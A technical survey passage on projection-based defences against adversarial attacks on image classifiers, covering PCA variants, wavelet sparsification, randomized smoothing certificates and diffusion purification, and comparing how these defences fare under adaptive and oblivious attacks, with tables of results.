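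An attack on closed-loop control that accounts for the defence is straightforward to construct. The attacker treats the controller's corrections as fixed, computes the gradient of the final pass through the network, takes a step and runs the controller again. The gradient is only approximate because the corrections also depend on the input.

Croce and colleagues trained their own network because the original was not public, and searched for settings that Chen and colleagues hadn't documented. The attacks had a limit of 2, the limit at which the original defence had looked strongest.

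| Test | Accuracy with control |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1% |
| PGD against the undefended network | 34.5% |
| PGD with approximate gradients through the defence | 9.5% |
| AutoPGD with the same gradients | 5.6% |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The undefended network scored 0%, so control still gained 5.6 points, but each prediction took 59 times as long. A better attack might reduce this gain further.

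The main weakness of this re-evaluation is that the copy was less robust than the original even under the oblivious attack, scoring 34.5% instead of 50%. The original settings might also have withstood the adaptive attack somewhat better, but they are unlikely to have preserved most of the gain, since the attack removed over four-fifths of it using only a rough gradient. The original paper also reported a strong alternative to the defence. After adversarial training, a network of the same design without any control scored 74% under PGD with a limit of 2 and had a clean accuracy of 83%.

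### The 2022 version

In their follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues stated that they kept the oblivious setting for the main experiments. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Oblivious attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no control | 94.71% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard training, linear control | 87.04% | 59.98% | – |
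| Standard training, autoencoders | 92.81% | 63.89% | – |
| Adversarial training, no control | 82.39% | 48.72% | 48.72% |
| Adversarial training, autoencoders | 87.51% | 66.61% | 48.77% |

For the adversarially trained network, the autoencoders added 17.89 points against an attacker who ignored them and 0.05 points, or five of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, against one who included them in the attack.

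The linear subspaces gave nearly as much protection as the autoencoders under the oblivious attack but reduced clean accuracy far more, by 7.7 points instead of 1.9. The autoencoders raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network by about 5 points, probably because Chen and colleagues trained them with the correct labels as well as on reconstruction, so they could learn to help with classification separately from removing perturbations.

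Part of the oblivious gain may also come from how AutoAttack works. Croce and colleagues warn that by default it returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 82.39% of clean images correctly and 48.72% under attack. With the default setting, AutoAttack would therefore have altered only 33.67% of the images that the controlled network received. The other two-thirds would have been clean images, where the autoencoders already improved performance. AutoAttack also does not strengthen an attack once it has succeeded, so a slight correction may reverse it.

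This second weakness matters more for standard networks, where AutoAttack succeeds on every image. The oblivious gains for these networks were also large on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where autoencoders raised one network's accuracy from 0.2% to 46.1% with a limit of 4. Without an adaptive test, such a figure mainly measures how easily a small change disrupts an attack on a different model.

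### What a defender can guarantee

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better attack may succeed. A certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that no perturbation in a given region can change the model's answer. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Samuel Pfrommer, Brendon Anderson and Somayeh Sojoudi, 2023) combines projection with randomized smoothing, a standard way of obtaining certificates.

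Ordinary randomized smoothing adds random normal noise to an input many times and returns the classifier's most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the most common answer has probability p, which is more than one half. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

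Projected smoothing adds the noise to the r coordinates inside the subspace. The argument then has three steps:

1. The smoothed classifier receives only the coordinates Vᵀx, so a perturbation z affects it only through Vᵀz.
2. The standard theorem, applied in r dimensions, guarantees the answer if Vᵀz is shorter than R.
3. Vᵀz has the same length as Pz, so the guarantee covers every z with ‖Pz‖ < R, however long Qz is.

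The certified region is a ball of radius R inside the subspace, extended without limit in the other d − r directions. In three dimensions with r = 2, it would be an infinitely long cylinder. In practice, only the range of permitted pixel values limits how far it extends in those other directions.

Inside the subspace, an attacker still needs only a perturbation of length R to leave the certified region. Projection doesn't improve this radius over ordinary smoothing of the same projected classifier. If a defender adds normal noise to all d coordinates and then projects, the remaining noise is normal in r dimensions with the same σ, so both procedures give the same p and R. Pfrommer and colleagues add a proof that the region extends much further in the other directions.

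When the number of components r is smaller, the guarantee is unlimited in more directions, and less of a random perturbation's length lies inside the subspace. For CIFAR-10 with 300 of 3,072 components, a random perturbation would typically have to be about 3.2R long to leave the certified region. But making r too small also reduces R, because a classifier with too little information gives less consistent answers under noise.

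For a linear classifier, R is exactly the margin after projection. Under the noise, the score has mean w·Px and standard deviation σ‖Pw‖₂, so p = Φ(w·Px/(σ‖Pw‖₂)) and R = w·Px/‖Pw‖₂. In the earlier example with four components and equal weights, the certified radius at the class mean is therefore largest at r = 2, although the certificate allows perturbations of any size in the most directions at r = 1.

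Pfrommer and colleagues compared certificates by volume and found theirs many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. Volume magnifies small differences in radius when there are many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, lengthening the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. An attacker looks for the nearest point outside the certified region, and the distance to that point is still R.

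The extra volume still has some value. Their certificates cover perturbations orthogonal to the subspace, and they found that networks without the projection were vulnerable to these perturbations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Projection rules out those attacks completely, even for an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but the defender has to protect the remaining r dimensions by other means.

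### How much would a real attacker know?

Defenders sometimes reply that the white-box setting is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an attacker should not generally have access to hidden states while the network is running, and in 2022 they noted that a competition on adversarial defences at a major conference had used the oblivious setting. Bhagoji and colleagues suggested that attackers with less knowledge may be more common in practice, but they tested against the strongest attacker because a system that withstands it doesn't depend on secrecy.

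This reply is partly right, because a company can keep its model on its own servers, and many attackers will reuse perturbations computed for another network. In one of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests, the attacker used a smaller network than the defender's and didn't know about the projection. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, projecting onto 40 components lowered the attack's success rate from 51.2% to 13.2%. The large gains measured against attackers who don't know about the defence are relevant to this kind of attack.

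But secrecy also protects an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner divided the MNIST training data in half, trained one network on each half and attacked the second using only the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average perturbation length of 5.1, compared with 2.05 when they attacked a network directly. Hiding the network's weights thus made perturbations about 2.5 times as long without any projection. When a defence is tested against an uninformed attacker, the baseline should therefore be an undefended network whose weights are also secret.

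The subspace is also hard to keep secret. Principal components depend on the data, so an attacker with a similar dataset can estimate the leading ones. The attacker doesn't need to know r, because the subspaces are nested. A perturbation confined to the first 20 components also lies in every larger subspace, so projecting onto one doesn't remove it. The confined perturbation may need to be larger, but the attacker can compute it without querying the defended model. An attacker with a copy of the network can also get the hidden states by running it.

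## Can a better-chosen subspace avoid the trade-off?

PCA finds the subspace with the lowest reconstruction error on clean data, regardless of how much of an adversarial perturbation survives projection. Under an ℓ∞ limit, some subspaces let through far less of the perturbation than others, so a defender could accept a slightly higher reconstruction error to get a much smaller surviving perturbation. This isn't possible under an ℓ2 limit, because every subspace contains perturbations of the full permitted length.

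### Robust PCA

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, measure a subspace's exposure by the ∞→2 norm of its projection. This is the largest ℓ2 length that Pz can have when no entry of z exceeds 1 in size. If the norm is κ and the attacker's limit is ε, the surviving perturbation has a length of at most κε. By the error identity, the worst-case squared error for a clean point x is then

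‖Qx‖² + κ²ε²

compared with dε² when there is no defence.

For a single component, κ is the sum of its absolute weights, as calculated earlier for ℓ∞ limits. In a 100-dimensional space, a component with all its weight on one pixel therefore has κ = 1. A component with a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 pixels has κ = 10 and lets all of the worst attack through.

In general, κ is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. The length of Pz equals the largest value of v·z over unit vectors v in the subspace. For a given v, the attacker maximises v·z by matching the sign of each entry of z to that of v, which gives ‖v‖₁. A subspace is therefore robust if none of its unit vectors spreads its weight over many pixels.

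Adding a direction to a subspace can't lower κ, because the larger subspace still contains all the old unit vectors. If each entry of z is +1 or −1 at random, the average of ‖Pz‖² is r, so ‖Pz‖ is at least √r for some choice of signs. κ is therefore at least √r, and it is at most √d. A well-chosen subspace can reduce the effect of the worst attack to that of random noise, but this effect still grows with r.

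In robust PCA, the defender looks for the projection of rank at most r that minimises the total reconstruction error, subject to a limit on κ. Even computing κ for a given subspace is NP-hard, since the worst z is one of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs, about 10³⁰ of them when d = 100. The defender must also search over subspaces, because the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix no longer give the answer. With r = 1 the problem becomes a form of sparse PCA, the search for a high-variance direction that uses few coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm solves this case exactly, assuming the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about the difficulty of certain graph problems.

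Their approximate algorithm replaces the projection with a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and replaces the limit on κ with a condition that a computer can check. This gives a convex problem. The algorithm solves it and keeps up to r eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. For any γ above 0, the resulting reconstruction error is at most 2 + γ times that of the best subspace within the limit, and κ exceeds the limit by a factor of at most

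√((π/2)(1 + 1/γ))

With γ = 1, the reconstruction error is at most 3 times the best and κ is at most 1.77 times the limit. Since 1.77² is about 3.14, the average worst-case squared error is at most about 3.14 times what the best subspace could guarantee. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over no defence only if the best subspace would cut this error to less than about a third of its undefended value.

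A low κ also helps if an attacker has tampered with the training data. When the attacker can shift every entry of every training point by up to δ, the extra reconstruction error per point grows with δ²κ², although the squared length of each point's shift can be as large as δ²d.

### Robust subspaces for images

The approximate algorithm is too slow for practical use, so *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a heuristic that takes some ordinary principal components and fills the remaining dimensions by sparse PCA. The heuristic tries different splits between the two, computes an upper bound on κ for each, and keeps the split with the lowest bound among those with an acceptable reconstruction error.

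On CIFAR-10, the subspaces kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel. The bounds on κ were between 17.4 and 17.5, compared with a minimum possible value of √200, or 14.1, and a maximum of 32. For the three channels together, the bound was 30.2 out of a possible 55.4, so at most 30% of an attack's maximum energy can survive, compared with 20% of the energy of random noise. The normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.0345. The 2019 paper had found subspaces of the same size that captured over 99% of the signal, with κ between 19 and 21. If the two papers measure signal in the same way, the subspaces with lower κ captured a few per cent less of it.

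These figures don't apply to ordinary pixel attacks. Both papers first use the discrete cosine transform to describe each image as a sum of wave patterns, then apply the ℓ∞ limit to the change in each pattern's coefficient. If the limit applied to pixels instead, any subspace containing the pattern for overall brightness would have the maximum κ, because that pattern has equal weight on every pixel. A defender could lower κ only by discarding information about brightness, which usually accounts for much of the variance in photographs. Awasthi and colleagues defend their choice of limit by showing that a large change to one wave pattern is visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09. This is a reasonable argument for limiting both kinds of change, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who brightens every pixel slightly, because this makes a large change to one coefficient.

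In that setting, the lower κ gives a larger certified ℓ∞ radius. A certified ℓ2 radius of R implies a certified ℓ∞ radius of R/κ with projection and R/√d without it. For the same R, the robust subspace makes the ℓ∞ radius 1.8 times as large as it is without projection.

Awasthi and colleagues also used ordinary PCA to improve the ℓ2 certificates. Randomized smoothing needs enough noise to hide an attack without hiding the image. If the noise is confined to an r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, its standard deviation in each direction can be √(d/r) times as large for the same total length. On CIFAR-10, for a certified accuracy of at least 35% at a radius of 1.0, their network had a clean accuracy of about 65%, compared with 50% for the same method without projection. At very small radii, the method did better without projection because projection discards some of the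 signal.

### Sparse PCA

Steunou and colleagues tested sparse PCA against pixel attacks. Their theory covers a linear classifier with weights u on the r coordinates Wx, where the rows of W are the components. The classifier's weights on the pixels are Wᵀu. If m is the score in favour of the correct class, no perturbation smaller than

m/‖Wᵀu‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm, or m/‖Wᵀu‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm,

can change the answer. These are the projected margins from earlier, with Wᵀu in place of Pw. For more than two classes, the defender computes a radius against each rival class and takes the smallest.

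The ℓ∞ radius is larger when the pixel weights have a smaller ℓ1 norm, and sparsity can reduce that norm considerably. On MNIST, a unit-length component with equal weight on all 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28. Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or about 39 pixels. A unit-length component with equal weight on 39 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 6.2, so a classifier that used only this component would have an ℓ∞ radius 4.5 times as large for the same score.

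The argument is weaker for ℓ2, because if the components are orthogonal and have unit length, ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂ however sparse they are, although Steunou and colleagues write that sparsity reduces both norms. The ℓ∞ advantage can also shrink when there are many components. A hundred components with 39 non-zero weights each have about five such weights per pixel in total, so a classifier that uses them all may still depend on nearly every pixel. Sparse components also capture less variance than ordinary ones, which could lower m. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't guarantee the score, but report that scores stayed competitive in practice.

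The experiments compared ordinary and sparse PCA by training the same small non-linear network behind each projection, with 100 to 200 components, and attacking the projection and network together. Clean accuracy was nearly identical. On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA. At a limit of 0.2, it was near chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. The gap was wider under attacks with many steps. The pattern was similar on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, though accuracy was lower overall.

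This is good evidence that PCA's choice of directions is not the best one against ℓ∞ attacks. Adding components still raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness, but the effect was smaller with sparse PCA. The ℓ2 results also favoured sparse PCA, but the perturbations were limited to a length of at most 0.20, well below the average of 2.05 that Carlini and Wagner needed against a convolutional network. Steunou and colleagues compared the two projections only with each other, so their results don't show whether sparse PCA would improve on a good network with no projection.

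### Keeping the largest coefficients in a fixed basis

A defender can also use a basis that doesn't depend on the training data and choose the subspace separately for each image. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes an image by its wavelet coefficients, which measure local patterns at different scales. The defence keeps the K largest of the d coefficients, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back to pixels.

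Because the image determines which coefficients are kept, an attack could change the selection. Let M be the largest ℓ1 norm of any wavelet in the basis. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit of ε changes each coefficient by at most Mε. If the clean image has only K non-zero coefficients, all larger than 2Mε in magnitude, they stay above Mε after the attack and the others reach at most Mε. The defence therefore keeps the same K coefficients and acts as an orthogonal projection onto the K corresponding directions.

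For a linear classifier with random weights, Marzi and colleagues prove that the defence reduces the effect of an oblivious attack to about K/d of its size without the defence. Against an adaptive attack, the earlier result for a random boundary guaranteed only √(K/d). Marzi and colleagues improve this to K/d times a power of log d, provided each basis pattern covers a small area. When K/d is 2%, √(K/d) is about 1/7, while K/d is 1/50 before the logarithmic factor is included. Small patterns help for the same reason as sparse components, so wavelets should work better against pixel attacks than cosine waves, which cover the whole image.

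They tested the defence on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack that changed each pixel by up to an eighth of its range lowered accuracy from 98.2% to zero. When they kept 2% of the coefficients, about 16 per digit, and retrained the classifier, an oblivious attack lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point and an adaptive one by about 4. The best share of coefficients to keep was between 1% and 5% for every pair of digits. A smaller K keeps the selection stable under larger attacks but discards more of the digit, so K has the same role as r.

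Marzi and colleagues note that an attack with repeated steps would do better than the adaptive attack, which assumes that the selection of coefficients stays fixed. At larger K that assumption failed, so the adaptive attack did less damage than the oblivious one. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) by treating a network as linear near each input. They again recommended keeping 1% to 5% of coefficients on MNIST. They report that this version withstood attacks with approximate gradients, which had broken several earlier defences based on compressing the input.

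### A task that needs less detail

How much a small subspace harms performance depends on the model's task. In one-class novelty detection, a model learns from examples of a single class, such as the digit 8, and must recognise anything else as unfamiliar. The usual method trains an autoencoder on the known class and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* argues that such a model can tolerate far more compression than a classifier, because it needs to preserve information about only one class. Losing detail from other inputs even helps, because it raises their reconstruction error.

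The defence uses PCA twice to compress the autoencoder's hidden state, which is a small grid with a vector at each position. The first PCA replaces each vector with one number, its coordinate along a single component. The second reduces the resulting grid of numbers to eight components. In the described architecture, this compresses about 8,000 hidden numbers to eight for a 32-by-32 image. The model learns the components during training along with its other weights.

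The table gives the average AUROC, where guessing scores 50%. The attack raises the reconstruction error of familiar inputs and lowers that of unfamiliar ones. The "both" columns show results for projection combined with adversarial training. MVTec-AD contains photographs of products with manufacturing defects, and ShanghaiTech contains surveillance video.

| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, both | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, adversarial training only | Attacked, both |
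|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 97.3% | 5.1% | 35.7% | 70.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 90.9% | 8.8% | 36.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| MVTec-AD | 66.7% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 24.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 52.3% | 49.8% | 3.4% | 16.8% | 22.3% |

On the first three datasets, projection improved both clean and attacked performance, so there was no visible trade-off. On the last two, clean performance fell by about 3 points. This fits the argument about detail, because a scratch on a product can be a small part of an otherwise normal picture. Attacked scores were better than guessing only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

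The attacks used gradients through the projection, and two further attacks designed against it did no more damage. However, the paper reports using one attack step, even for methods that normally take many. If that isn't a misprint, stronger attacks would probably lower the scores.

The experiments don't test the argument that compares novelty detection with classification. Some classifiers also tolerate heavy compression near their output, as the five-dimensional subspace in BERT showed. This tolerance depends mainly on how much information the later layers still need, which is often very little for novelty detection.

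### Curved surfaces

A curved surface can hold the same data in fewer dimensions than a linear subspace can. Suppose clean data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane. A one-dimensional PCA subspace loses half the variance, and a two-dimensional one removes no perturbation. A defence that moves each input to the nearest point on the circle leaves clean data unchanged and needs only one number per point, the angle. It returns the perturbed input (1.1, 0) to the clean point (1, 0). But if the attacker moves (1, 0) around the circle to (0.995, 0.100), the defence leaves the input there because it is still on the circle.

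The same holds for any defence f that leaves points on its surface unchanged. If x and x + z are both on the surface, then f(x + z) = x + z, so the defence removes none of the perturbation z. An autoencoder with a bottleneck of r numbers can respond to small changes in at most r independent directions around each input, so its bottleneck size plays the same role as the dimension of a linear subspace. This is consistent with the white-box test in which Chen and colleagues' autoencoders added almost no robustness.

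Newer defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds random noise to the input, up to step t of the model's noise scale, then uses the model to remove it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) explains the effect of this defence with a simplified model in which clean data are normally distributed. Each small step towards more probable images multiplies the input's coordinate along component i by 1 − h/λᵢ, where h is the step size. The table shows how much of a coordinate remains when h = 0.1.

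| Clean variance | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 97% | 88% | 59% | 8% |
| After 20 steps | 88% | 60% | 12% | 0% |

This is a form of component-wise shrinkage, and it affects the clean coordinates as much as the perturbation. More steps remove more of both the attack and the signal, much as a smaller r does. The surface is curved in a real diffusion model, but Liu and Wei also conclude that the process compresses perturbations off the surface and largely preserves those along it.

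For any purifier f, the error splits into two parts that correspond to lost signal and surviving perturbation:

f(x + z) − x = [f(x) − x] + [f(x + z) − f(x)]

For a linear projection, the parts are −Qx and Pz. For purifiers in general, the two parts needn't be orthogonal, so their squared lengths don't always add up. Liu and Wei found that the first part dominates on CIFAR-10. After an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, images were on average 1.08 from the clean original in ℓ2 distance, and purification increased this to 3.64. But when they used the same random noise each time, purification reduced the distance between nearby versions of an image and their average from 1.00 to 0.24. Purification therefore helps by making different perturbed versions more alike, even though it moves them further from the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses (2026)*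 also found that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and rarely restore the original input.

The next table shows the effect of the noise level. The middle row gives the share of a small random perturbation's length that remains, and the last row gives accuracy against an attacker who knows the random noise in advance.

| Noise step t | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
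| Surviving length | 55% | 42% | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

Robust accuracy was still rising at t = 150. Liu and Wei report that clean accuracy, about 86% at t = 100, drops substantially when t becomes large, so robust accuracy should eventually fall too. Losing signal can also harm generalisation. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses (2025)* found that diffusion purification can have this effect on classifiers, particularly when colours vary.

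An attacker usually can't predict the random noise, and at t = 100 that uncertainty raised accuracy under the same attack from 23.7% to 71.9%. Averaging gradients over many random draws lowered accuracy to 59.3%, and Liu and Wei cite two other evaluations of diffusion purification that found about 46%. The 23.7% is therefore pessimistic for a defender who draws new noise each time, but it is the better measure of how much perturbation the purification itself removes. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) says that purifiers that rely on randomness, including diffusion models, are particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks that use accurate gradients.

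Some attacks avoid noise by staying close to natural images. *NatADiff (2025)* generates adversarial images with a diffusion model and notes that natural-looking examples are known to get past defences designed for small perturbations.

The noise level also mattered most in a recent test on web-shop pages like those AI agents read. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification (2026)* found that estimating a noise level or mask for each page gave no more robustness than using a single noise level for all pages. On 60 pages, an adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1% for a defence that adds random noise, and from 40.0% to 8.3% for JPEG compression.
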